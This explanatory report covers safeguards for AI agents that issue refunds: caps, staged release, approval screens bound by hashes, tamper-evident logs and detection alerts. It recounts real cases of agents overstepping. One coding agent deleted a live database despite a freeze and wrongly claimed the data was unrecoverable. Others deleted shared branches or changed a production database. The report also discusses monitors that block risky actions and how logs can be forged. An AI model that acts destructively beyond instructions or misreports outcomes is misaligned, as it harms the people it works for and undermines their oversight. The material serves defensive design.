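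### Dry runs, staged release and reversal windows

A dry run performs every step of an action except the last. Before shop A lets the agent pay anyone, it can run the agent on real requests for a week while employees continue to issue the refunds. The log will then show what the agent proposed next to what an employee paid, and the shop can examine every difference. For a command that changes a database, a dry run can count the records it would affect. If the agent is supposed to delete one test order but its command matches 9,000 orders, the count gives it a chance to stop, and code can require it to stop.

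Dry runs miss problems that only appear when the effects are real, such as customers discovering that a certain story always gets them a refund. Staged release addresses this by first giving the agent a small share of real work. It might handle 1% of chats with a cap of €100 a day, then 10%, then all of them.

Each stage has to be long enough to reveal rare faults, because a first day without errors is only weak evidence that the agent works. If one refund in a thousand goes wrong, the chance of seeing at least one bad refund among *n* is 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 5% after 50 refunds and 95% after 3,000.

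A reversal window is a period in which the shop can still cancel an action. If the code holds each refund for *d* hours before sending it, money only leaves for refunds older than that, and the bound becomes:

$$L \le \min(C,\; m \times r \times \max(0,\, t-d))$$

If the shop holds each refund for two hours and still takes three hours to detect and stop the fault, it can lose at most €2,000, provided it cancels every refund still waiting. With a three-hour hold, it would lose nothing. Card refunds often take days to reach the customer anyway, so few people would notice the delay. Asking customers to return money already sent is much less reliable than cancelling a refund, because they may refuse or have already spent it.

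For deletions, the equivalent is to mark records as deleted and keep them for a month. This only helps if the agent doesn't have permission to erase the kept records.

### The Replit database deletion

Limits on repeated actions don't help when a single action can do all the damage. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, a company that hosts software projects. By his public account, the agent deleted his live database after he had told it to make no more changes. It also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but the restore function worked when he tried it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced automatic separation of development and live databases.

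In the formula, *m* was the whole database, so a limit of one deletion a day would have allowed the entire loss. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction in a chat, which the model could ignore. A read-only credential for the live database would have enforced the freeze, as would the separation Replit introduced afterwards.

The agent wrongly said that the data could not be restored, and an operator who believed it might have given up on data he could recover. The opposite mistake would be worse, because an agent that wrongly treats a deletion as reversible has less reason to avoid it. Operators should test whether they can restore a backup before anything goes wrong, rather than rely on the agent's output.

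Other coding agents have made similar mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists internal incidents in which the company's agent deleted remote branches (shared copies of code) after misreading an instruction, and tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes these to the model taking more initiative than the user intended. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which may have meant only the copies on the user's own machine.

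### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

A counter can keep total refunds under €3,000 because it only has to add up the amounts. It is harder to predict what someone could learn by combining several pieces of information. Suppose a company lets an assistant report average salaries but never an individual's. With two permitted questions, a user could learn that the average monthly salary is €3,000 for a team of ten and €2,900 for the nine members other than Ana. Ana's salary is then ten times €3,000 minus nine times €2,900, which is €3,900.

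Database researchers have known about such attacks for decades. Surapani and colleagues argue that agents make the problem worse because people use them to combine sources. A personal assistant with access to a user's calendar, location, emails and contacts can work out relationships that can't be found in any one of them. The refund agent could similarly combine delivery addresses with messages such as "we're away until the 20th" to work out which houses are empty.

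Surapani and colleagues call a limit on such combinations an aggregation bound, and they identify aggregation bounds and runtime enforcement as the two principal gaps in current systems. They rated ten families of mechanisms, from login tokens to sandboxes. Eight did not provide an aggregation bound at all, and the other two, information-flow control and records of where data came from, provided one only partially. Every other requirement had at least one mechanism rated better than partial.

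Information-flow labels are not enough because they track which sources contributed to an output but not what the output reveals. Older defences for databases, such as auditing queries or adding random noise to the answers, assume a fixed set of data and questions with numerical answers. They don't apply directly to an agent that switches between reading emails and a calendar.

Two members of Surapani's team assigned the ratings, which cover only the literature the team reviewed, so an effective mechanism may exist elsewhere. The team's requirement also concerns information, not money. For refunds, spending caps with a shared counter provide an aggregation bound and work well.

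The shop can only partly limit the disclosure of information. It can cap the number of customers whose records one session may open. It can also forbid particular sequences, such as sending an outside email after reading a confidential file, even when each step would be acceptable alone. Surapani and colleagues suggest asking, before deployment, whether any two permitted tools would together disclose more than the task requires, and whether anything limits that combination. They expect that most organisations can't currently answer satisfactorily.

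### Automatic stops

When refunds reach a limit, the software can refuse each further refund or stop the agent altogether. Refusing is enough if the shop is just busy. But a burst of refusals can also mean that something is wrong with the agent, and then the software should stop it.

Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, limits how many blocked actions an agent can attempt. A second model checks risky actions before they run. According to Anthropic, if it blocks three in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user to step in, or ends the process if no user is present. The limit of three catches an agent that keeps trying to get past the same obstacle, and the limit of 20 catches one that mixes forbidden actions with harmless ones.

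Stopping an agent must not depend on the agent following instructions. OWASP recommends stopping agents at the infrastructure level, for example by revoking their credentials or cutting off their access to tools. For shop A, this means disabling the payment credential, because the model might not follow a message telling it to issue no more refunds. The agent can still answer questions about deliveries while new refund requests wait for an employee.

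Payments already on their way are harder to stop. In one test that Surapani and colleagues propose, a user withdraws a task after 45 minutes, and the system must refuse the agent's query at minute 50. The test also covers a query that is still running when the user withdraws the task and an agent that tries to reuse a stored credential. Shop A should time a full stop in the same way, since every extra 15 minutes can add as much as €500 to the product in the loss formula.

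Somebody could trigger the stop on purpose, for example by flooding a shop with claims until it reaches its cap. Separate limits for each shop confine the disruption to one shop, whose customers wait longer but don't lose money. Only a person should be able to restart the agent, and only after finding out why it stopped.

### The market-access rule for automated trading

Stock markets have had to deal with fast, repeated, fully authorized mistakes for much longer than users of AI agents have. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers with direct access to a stock exchange. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) contains close equivalents of most of the limits above:

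| What the rule requires of a broker | Equivalent for shop A |
|---|---|
| Reject orders that would take a customer or the firm past a total set in advance | the €3,000 daily cap |
| Reject orders outside limits on price or size, singly or over a short period | €50 per refund and 40 refunds an hour |
| Reject orders that appear to be duplicates | idempotency keys |
| Keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits | no customer or agent can change a limit |
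| Review the controls at least once a year, with the chief executive certifying them | a named manager reviews the limits and signs the result |

The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains that errors in automated processes "can rapidly compound". A broker that uses separate control systems for different exchanges has to coordinate them, as in the earlier example of the 20 agents. It should also be able to show why it chose a threshold and how that threshold limits its losses.

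The best-known failure under the rule happened at Knight Capital, a US broker, on 1 August 2012, after the firm deployed new code incorrectly. The SEC found that Knight traded more than 397 million shares, acquired several billion dollars' worth of unwanted positions, and lost more than $460 million. Knight had capital thresholds and a tool that monitored its risk. But Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary of the case, explains that the tool was not linked to order entry, so exceeding a threshold did not stop any orders. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails identifying an error, but nobody acted on them that day.

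Knight had a value for *C* but nothing that enforced it. A dashboard that turns red when shop A's refunds pass €3,000 would not enforce the limit either. The case also shows that regulation is not always enough, because the rule already applied to Knight and the firm broke it.

A shop could copy some practices that brokers have since developed. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, describes two ways to limit a total in *Market Access Controls*. Some firms set many small limits that add up to a reasonable figure, and others add up activity across accounts and systems before each trade. Shop A could do the first by giving each of its 20 agents a cap of €150. The agents would need no shared counter, but a busy agent that reached its cap would turn customers away while others had money left. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* recommends a documented process for approving temporary increases and then returning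 limits to their original values. Shop A's higher Christmas cap should likewise expire automatically in January.

The rule is good evidence that an industry can build such limits into very fast systems and operate them for years. It doesn't show how much money the limits save, because nobody knows which losses would have happened without them.

### What an approver needs to see

Shop A sends refunds above €50 to a manager. Her approval acts as a limit on size, because larger refunds need her consent, and on number, because she can only read so many requests in a day. It works only if she can tell a good request from a bad one. For a €180 refund, the screen could show:

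```
Refund           €180 to the card used for order 8120
Customer paid    €180, no earlier refunds
Reason given     "parcel never arrived"
Courier record   delivered 3 December, signed for
Agent read       message 92, order 8120, courier record
Refunded today   €1,310 of €3,000
Valid            this refund only, until 17:00 today
Choices          approve once / change amount / refuse
```

The manager can see in a few seconds that the courier record contradicts the customer's reason. Surapani and colleagues would also show which kinds of data the action involves and what authority the agent has for the task.

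Code should fill in these lines from the tool call and the shop's own records. If the model writes the summary, a false claim in the customer's message could appear on the manager's screen as fact. Similarly, Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from the input of the model that checks Claude Code's actions, so that the agent can't talk the checker into a bad decision.

### Tying an approval to one action

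An approval should cover exactly what the manager saw. When she approves a refund, the code can store a hash, a short value computed from the tenant, order, amount, currency and destination. Just before paying, it computes the hash again from the values it is about to send. If the agent has since changed €180 to €190, the hashes differ and the code blocks the refund. The code also marks the approval as used so it can't authorize a second refund.

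Vague approvals cause errors in practice. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its checking model had let through and found that the model had usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the model treated this as consent to overwrite the change's history. Tying each approval to a hash of the exact arguments removes the need to interpret what the user approved.

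Approvals can also become outdated. The courier may find the parcel an hour after the manager approves the refund, or the customer may decide he wants a replacement. Surapani and colleagues call this authorization decay. Shop A's approvals should therefore expire at a fixed time, or sooner if the order changes. Their lifetimes shouldn't be very short, because a manager who has to approve the same refund three times will start looking for a way to approve everything at once.

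### When people approve almost everything

By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

An attentive user would approve 97% of commands if 97% of them were safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's checking model blocked 89% of the same commands.

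The testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so people protecting their own code would probably do better. Anthropic also published the figures to justify making auto mode the default. But the fall from 17% to 5% is harder to dismiss, because all the testers worked under the same artificial conditions.

Users also turn off approval requests. Anthropic reports that 62% had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

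In an earlier test of automatic checking, Anthropic found that the checking model wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections were probably about quality rather than danger, but they suggest that people read plans. If a delivery van catches fire and Shop A needs to refund 30 customers, one request listing all 30 orders and the €1,140 total would probably get more attention than 30 separate requests.

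The shop should also set its limits assuming that the manager will miss some errors. If ten wrong refunds of €400 reached her and she caught as small a share as the testers did, the shop would pay out about €3,500. Approved refunds should therefore count towards the daily cap, and a second person should have to approve any refund that would take the total over the cap.

Many organisations now require human approval for fewer AI actions. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least chosen option.

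A shop that keeps human approval can measure how well it works by repeating Anthropic's experiment on a small scale. Once a week, the software could show the manager a plainly wrong refund, such as €180 for a parcel the customer has already confirmed receiving, and record whether she refuses it. The code must prevent these test refunds from ever being paid. If she approves most of them, the shop should send her fewer requests or lower the cap.

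## Storing the record: integrity, privacy and retention

Shop A needs a complete, unaltered log to count the wrong refunds its manager approved or to check that it stayed under its daily cap. A crash can leave a gap in the log, and a dishonest employee can edit an entry. The shop will also have to delete parts of the log eventually, because it contains customers' personal data.

### Writing the intention first

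Suppose the software pays the €40 refund on order 7731 and crashes before it logs anything. The customer has his money, but the log looks the same as if he had never asked. After a restart, the software might pay him again.

Databases avoid this problem with write-ahead logging. As *LogAct* (2026) explains, the database writes a description of each change to a log before it makes the change. For the refund, the steps would be:

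1. The code writes an entry with the order, the amount, the results of the checks and the idempotency key.
2. It waits until the storage system confirms that it has saved the entry.
3. It calls the payment service.
4. It writes a second entry with the outcome and the payment service's reference.

A crash then leaves a gap that somebody can see:

| When the software crashes | What the log contains | Did the money go out? |
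|---|---|---|
| Before the first entry is safe | nothing, or part of an entry | no |
| Between steps 2 and 3 | the intention only | no |
| Between steps 3 and 4 | the intention only | probably |
| After step 4 | the intention and the outcome | the second entry gives the answer |

The log is the same in the two middle cases, so it doesn't show whether the code paid the refund. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, notes that an action and the record of its result remain two separate operations, and a crash can always happen between them. The code therefore has to check whether the payment service has a refund with that idempotency key.

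*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) proposes that when a crash leaves a call without a result, the harness (the software that runs an agent) should either insert a stand-in result, "outcome unknown, check before repeating", or refuse to continue the conversation until a person has found out what happened. For refunds, ordinary code should do the checking, because a model might propose the refund again despite the stand-in.

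Refunds are an easy case because payment services keep their own records. *LogAct* points out that databases recover by undoing or repeating changes whose structure they know, but an agent's action can be almost anything and has no predefined undo. If an agent crashes while sending an email, somebody may have to search the mail server's log to find out whether it was sent.

The code also needs a strict test for whether an entry has been saved. In its tests, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* counts an entry as written once the harness has handed it to the operating system, which may hold it in memory before putting it on disk. Such an entry survives an agent crash but might not survive a power cut. Before issuing a refund, the code should wait until the entry is on disk or a second machine has a copy, which usually takes milliseconds.

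Shop A can test this arrangement by killing the software before, during and after a refund in the payment service's test mode. After each restart, every refund in the log should have exactly one result, even if that result is "unknown".

### When the log stops working

Suppose the log's disk fills up when the agent has a valid €40 refund to pay. If the code pays without logging, the customer gets the money on time, but nobody can later explain the payment, and an attacker could break the log before requesting refunds. If the code refuses to pay, honest customers have to wait, and an attacker who can fill the disk can stop every refund.

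When an agent can't log its actions, refusing to issue refunds is better than issuing them unlogged, because a delay of a few hours does little harm. The agent can still answer questions about opening hours, but it shouldn't open customers' orders, because an unlogged disclosure is as hard to investigate as an unlogged payment. A system that warns nurses when a patient's condition gets worse should keep sending alerts without a log, because a missing alert could do far more harm than a missing log entry.

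A local buffer lets the shop refuse fewer refunds while the main log is down. Each copy of the agent saves entries on its own machine and forwards them when the main log recovers. The buffer needs a limit because its entries are lost if the machine fails. If each of the shop's 20 copies may hold entries for at most €100 of refunds, the shop can lose the records of at most €2,000 of refunds. Once a copy reaches its limit, it should refuse further refunds.

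If the code can't write the first log entry, which records the intended refund, it can still refuse the refund. If the second entry, which records the outcome, fails after the money has gone out, the log still shows the intended refund, and the code can add the outcome later. The operator also needs an alarm that doesn't depend on the log.

### Four levels of integrity

The people who run an agent can often edit its log too, and they may have reasons to. Nian and colleagues grade the protection against this on four levels:

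| Level | How it works | What somebody could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0. None | an ordinary file or database table | change or delete any entry unnoticed |
| 1. Append-only | the storage accepts new entries but prevents deletion and reordering | alter the contents of an entry, because no cryptography protects them |
| 2. Hash-chained | each entry depends on a hash of the one before | rebuild the chain after an edit |
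| 3. Signed | a private key signs each entry or batch | forge entries with a stolen key |

Nian and colleagues found that only two of the approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Aegis writes records at level 3.

### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, the software computes each hash $h_i$ from the current entry $e_i$ and the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1},\, e_i)$$

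Real systems use a function such as SHA-256 for *H*, which is too complicated to work out by hand. A toy version can multiply the previous hash by 7, add the refund amount and keep the last three digits. With a starting value of 1, a log of three refunds looks like this:

| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €40 | 7 × 1 + 40 = 47 | 047 |
| 2 | €95 | 7 × 47 + 95 = 424 | 424 |
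| 3 | €25 | 7 × 424 + 25 = 2,993 | 993 |

An employee sent the €95 to a friend and wants it to look like €15. If he changes only the amount, anyone who recomputes the second hash gets 7 × 47 + 15 = 344 instead of the stored 424. If he also changes the stored hash to 344, the third hash no longer matches, because 7 × 344 + 25 = 2,433, whose last three digits are 433 instead of the stored 993.

But if the employee controls the whole log, he can change the third hash as well. He can store 344 and 433, which makes the chain consistent again. He needs no secret, because the hash function is public. He could also delete the third entry, since the first two still form a valid chain.

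An auditor can detect both changes if she already has the latest hash (993) and the number of entries (3). *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a hash-chained log for a biosecurity tool, recommends keeping these two values outside the log for this reason. Shop A could send them every hour to its accountant, or to storage that the agent's operators can't change. The employee could still rewrite anything logged since the last copy, which could be up to 40 refunds at 40 an hour.

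The toy function would also give 424 if someone changed the refund in the second entry to €1,095, so that edit would go unnoticed. With SHA-256, nobody has ever found two texts that have the same hash.

### Keys and signatures

If the software computes each hash with HMAC, the keyed function that macaroons use, an employee who doesn't have the secret key can't compute the replacement hashes needed to rebuild the chain. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a keyed chain against five kinds of tampering, including changing a field, deleting a middle entry and swapping two entries. The verifier detected the tampering in all 500 trials. This result follows from the mathematics when the attacker lacks the key, so the test mainly shows that the code works. None of the five attacks removed only the last entry, which would have left a shorter but valid chain.

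With HMAC, an auditor who can check the log can also forge it, because HMAC uses the same key for both. A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. The software signs the log with a private key, and the auditor checks the signature with a public key that can't produce signatures.

A signature doesn't help if the employee can use the private key, because he could rebuild the chain and sign it again. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) acknowledges that its own keyed chain likewise offers no proof against an attacker who controls the key. Shop A should keep the private key in a separate service that signs each entry number only once. It should still send copies of the latest hash outside, in case somebody steals the key.

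The signature also has to be made when the software writes the entry. Nian and colleagues point out that signing an old log protects it only from then on. If shop A signs last year's log today, the signature can't show that nobody edited the log before then.

All of this cryptography predates *NovaFabric* (2026), which applies it to records of agent runs and summarises the earlier work. Schneier and Kelsey designed a log in which an intruder can't secretly alter entries from before the break-in. The usual method replaces the key after each entry and destroys the old one. Crosby and Wallach arranged the hashes in a tree, so that an auditor can check one entry among a million with about 20 hashes. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, uses a similar tree across the internet. A shop should use an existing library, since a home-made scheme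 is likely to contain mistakes.

### False and missing entries

A valid chain with an outside copy shows that nobody has changed the entries since the copy was made, but the entries may have been false from the start. If a bug makes the software log €40 when it sends €400, the software will chain and sign the wrong figure.

The log may also be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log passes verification and records three external emails, while the company's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unlogged route, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have sent it from the account.

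Zhao proves that signing a log cannot show that it is complete. Shop A's agent might issue 30 refunds in a day and log them all. It might instead issue the same 30 and one more that it never logs. The log, hashes and signatures are identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same answer for both. Such a rule can therefore never safely conclude that the agent logged every refund.

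To be sure that no refund is missing from its log, Shop A needs a record that the agent's software doesn't write, such as the payment service's list of refunds. Comparing the two reveals any refunds the log omits, as well as logged refunds that the service has no record of, which are errors or fabrications. The comparison covers only the actions that the second record covers, so if the agent can also issue gift cards, the shop needs a list from the gift card system too.

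Most agents seem to have no second record. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks, and in all of them only the harness wrote the record. It also tested whether language models and people could spot altered records, and the best reader noticed only half of the alterations. Zhao cites a result from the Hearsay research in which a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

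### Recovering from a missing log

If the log is gone, an investigator may have only the text that the agents produced. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes in full the hidden-signal method for working out which agent wrote what. Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts the probabilities of the words it writes, and an auditor who has the keys can score each stretch of text against them.

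In one test, a language model had to read transcripts of tasks that several agents had worked on and failed, and name the agent responsible. It either read the whole transcript at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly narrowed the search to half of what remained.

| How the model searched | Agents' names present, no signal | Names removed, no signal | Names removed, with signal |
|---|---|---|---|
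| Whole transcript | 54.3% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% |
| Repeated halving | 44.1% | 0.0% | 22.0% |

Removing the names made the task almost impossible. The hidden signal restored about half of the original accuracy, but the model still blamed the wrong agent at least three times out of four. The paper's much higher scores, 82% to 87%, come from a different test, identifying which agent wrote each token.

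The method also works only if the agents add the signal as they write. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the researchers didn't test it against anyone trying to remove or forge it. A refund tool call is probably too short to carry a reliable signal. Even if the method worked perfectly, it would identify only the agent. The shop would still lack the approval and the amount paid, so a backup of the log would be more useful and much simpler.

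### What the inputs contain

The messages and order notes that help an investigator may also include a customer's address, a remark about an illness or a password pasted by mistake. They may even include another tenant's material. If a bug showed the agent one of shop B's orders, copying the input into shop A's log would spread the leak.

The conventions from OpenTelemetry offer three options for the content of model calls:

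- Record no content. This is the default.
- Record the content in the span. This suits testing, or systems with a manageable volume and a telemetry store that meets privacy rules.
- Store the content elsewhere and put a reference to it in the span. This suits production systems with large volumes or sensitive data.

The third option suits the refund agent best, because engineers often share access to telemetry and most of them don't need to read customers' messages. The inference record should contain a hash of the stored text as well as the reference, so that an investigator can check that nobody has changed the text.

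Separate storage also lets the shop delete a customer's message without breaking the hash chain, because the chained entry contains only the message's hash, not the message itself. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) also encrypts the content by default and lets the operator disclose individual events. If the shop used a separate encryption key for each customer, it could destroy one key to make every copy of that customer's text unreadable, including those in backups.

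### Who can read what

A customer disputing a refund and a developer looking for a bug need different parts of the record. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that a full trace may expose sensitive data, while a short summary may leave out the evidence somebody needs to challenge a decision. They recommend different views for different readers, all linked to the same action identifier. For shop A, these could be:

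| Reader | View |
|---|---|
| Customer | his own refund, the reason for the decision, and how to challenge it |
| Shop A's manager | shop A's refunds, checks and approvals, and the messages in a complaint she is handling |
| Developer | versions, errors and timings, with redacted text |
| Auditor | the full inference records and outside hashes, with stored text on request |

Permission to read a stored text should depend on which tenant each document in it belongs to. If shop B's order ended up in one of shop A's conversations, shop A's manager shouldn't be able to open that part. The store should also log each time somebody opens a text.

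Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, but only one clearly described a way for people to contest an action. Companies may have unpublished procedures, so these counts don't measure how often customers can challenge a decision.

### Redaction and keyed hashes

The software has to redact sensitive parts of a text before it first stores the text, because copies quickly reach backups and search indexes. Pattern matching finds most card numbers and access tokens, but it is much less reliable for names and addresses in ordinary sentences.

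Redaction can also remove evidence. In the supplier fraud, the new bank account number was the most important part of the email. If the code replaces every email address with "[EMAIL]", nobody can tell whether ten refund requests came from ten people or from one.

Replacing each identifier with a hash still shows which entries share an identifier, because the same identifier always produces the same hash. But a plain hash gives little protection to identifiers that can be guessed. There are only a billion nine-digit phone numbers, and a modern graphics card can compute billions of SHA-256 hashes a second. An attacker who steals the log can hash every possible number and look for matches. A four-digit customer number such as 1182 would be even easier to find, since there are only 10,000 possibilities.

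A keyed hash prevents an attacker from recovering logged values by guessing them, because without the secret key the attacker can't compute the hash of a guess to compare it with the log. The shop must store the key away from the log, and the company that runs the agent should use a different key for each shop, so that nobody can match customers of shop A with customers of shop B. The hash of a stored message needs a key too, because an attacker could easily guess a short message such as "yes, please refund it".

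Keyed hashes don't make the log anonymous. Anyone with the key can hash a guessed identifier and look for a match, and a reader without the key can still see, for example, that one person made twelve claims in a month. European data protection law therefore treats the hashes as personal data for a shop that has the key.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between providers, who develop an AI system or market it under their own name, and deployers, who use one in their work. Three of its provisions deal directly with the logs of high-risk systems:

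| Provision | Who it applies to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | providers, through the design of the system | the system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime, including those needed to identify risks and monitor its operation |
| Article 19 | providers | keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
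| Article 26(6) | deployers | keep the automatic logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months |

The six-month minimum applies unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

In the refund case, the company that built and runs the agent would be the provider and the shops would be deployers. Each has to keep only the logs under its own control. If the company stores everything and shop A can see only a dashboard, the company would probably have most of the duty to keep logs. Their contract should specify who keeps which logs and what happens to the logs if shop A leaves.

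A refund agent is probably not high-risk, so these articles wouldn't apply to it. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The articles would apply to a similar agent that screened job applicants.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also postponed the duties. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by EU safety law. Under Article 111(2) of the Act, most systems on the market before the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly.

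The table above follows the Act as adopted in 2024. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the later amendments in the text, and providers should check the three provisions there.

Article 12 leaves most of the details open. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must include the time of each use and the people who verified the result. Zhao objects that the article requires recording without specifying which records would settle a particular claim. A provider could therefore log many events and still be unable to show that a person approved every large refund.

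### How long to keep the logs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to shop A's logs, whether or not the agent is high-risk. Its data minimisation principle allows the shop to process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. The storage limitation principle allows the shop to keep that data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires.

These principles conflict with the logging duties less than they first seem to. Article 12 requires a record of events, which doesn't always mean the full text of every conversation. And the six-month minimum doesn't give anyone permission to keep everything for six months. The shop can set different periods for different data, for example:

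| Data | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of chats with no proposed action | 30 days | finding recent faults |
| Full text of chats with a proposed refund | 6 months | complaints and card disputes that arrive late |
| Inference record, with keyed identifiers | 2 years | audits and repeated patterns |
| Outside copies of hashes and entry counts | as long as the records they protect | detecting edits |

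These periods are only examples. Accounting law may require the shop to keep payment records for much longer, and the shop should be able to justify each period. It also needs a way to suspend deletion for only the records involved when a customer complains or somebody discovers a breach.

Storage costs are rarely a good reason to delete the compact records early. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that a million runs a day, each recording a thousand 512-byte events, would produce only about half a terabyte a day, and shop A's agent is far less busy.

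Routine deletion has to leave the hash chain verifiable. When the shop deletes entries older than two years, it should keep the hash of the last deleted entry, because the hash of the first remaining entry depends on it. A signed note of the date and the range of deleted entries lets an auditor tell routine deletion from tampering.

### The status of ISO/IEC 24970

An international standard for AI logs is close to completion. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2026), describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. ISO intends the standard for use with a risk management system. Voting on the draft ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026.

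Zhao cites an ISO project record that puts the final draft at stage 50.20, the final vote, from 28 August 2026. ISO's page has also listed the standard as "Under publication", which normally comes after that vote. Buyers of a product that claims to follow ISO/IEC 24970 should therefore check whether ISO has published the standard and which version the vendor used.

Providers of high-risk systems will probably need a European standard as well. VDE, a German technical association, describes a draft, EN 18229-1, which refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and covers topics such as choosing which events to log and helping deployers monitor a system. The draft was still awaiting approval in late September 2026 and is meant to become a harmonised standard under the AI Act. If the EU publishes a reference to it in its Official Journal, regulators will presume that systems following it meet the requirements it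 covers. Until then, each provider has to justify its own choice of events to log.

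## Detecting and investigating harmful actions from logs

Shop A now has a signed record of every proposed refund, but its manager can't read thousands of entries a day. Software has to pick out the few she should review. When one of those entries turns out to record a harmful action, somebody has to work out what happened and tell the people it affected.

### Fixed rules, usual behaviour and linked accounts

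The simplest alert is a fixed rule, such as "notify the manager when a customer receives two refunds in a week". An alert doesn't block any action, so its threshold can be lower than the effect limit, which for shop A is three refunds a week. Fixed rules are easy to explain and test, but they treat all callers alike. Twelve refunds in an hour would be normal for an employee who handles returns all day but very odd for one who works in the warehouse.

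A second method compares each caller with their own history. Suppose an employee issues an average of λ = 4 refunds an hour by hand. If her refunds arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of *k* or more in an hour is:

$$P(X \ge k) = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^j}{j!}$$

For *k* = 12 this is about 0.09%. She works about 2,000 hours a year, so the rule would raise roughly two false alerts a year about her, or about one a week across 30 such employees. Real work comes in bursts, so the true number would be higher. As with the fraud score, most alerts will be false if the behavior the rule is meant to detect is rare enough.

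This comparison also needs a history, which a new customer doesn't have, so the shop can only compare him with other new customers. A patient thief can slowly raise his own average until theft looks normal, which is a good reason to keep the fixed rules as well.

Neither method detects one person using many accounts. If 12 accounts each claim two €40 refunds a week, the shop loses €960 a week and no account reaches the limit. Software can look for details that the accounts share, such as a payment card, a delivery address, a device or nearly identical messages. A shared card is good evidence of a shared owner, but a shared internet address is a weak link because it might belong to a university with thousands of students. Weak links can also chain together. One account may share an address with a second, which shares a network with a third, until the software has grouped hundreds of strangers.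 Requiring one strong link or two weak ones before grouping two accounts avoids most of these mistakes.

The keyed hashes in shop A's log still allow such matching within the shop. But because each shop has its own key, the company that runs the agent can't link a fraudster's accounts at shop A with his accounts at shop B.

### Two alerts for the refund agent

The first alert looks for repeated denials followed by success. Suppose a customer asks for €45 back on order 8216:

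| Time | Reason he gives | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | changed his mind | denied: the return period has ended |
| 10:05 | parcel came late | denied: the courier delivered on time |
| 10:09 | wrong colour | denied: the colour matches the order |
| 10:14 | arrived broken | allowed |

Each decision is reasonable on its own, but together they suggest that he tried reasons until one worked. The rule could be:

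```
alert if, for one tenant, caller and order, within 24 hours:
  the checks denied 3 or more requests
  and then allowed one
```

The rule uses the tenant, the caller, the order number, the request identifier, the result of each check, the permitted action and the times. The request identifier keeps the rule from counting the model's own retries. On order 7731, the checks refused €400 and then allowed €40, but both proposals came from one request, so that customer shouldn't count as someone who was refused and came back.

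The rule should trigger an alert when the refund is permitted, because an alert triggered by the completed refund arrives after the money has gone. If the shop holds refunds for two hours before sending them, the manager has time to read the four messages and cancel the refund. She may decide not to, since an honest customer with a broken lamp might also begin by saying he has changed his mind.

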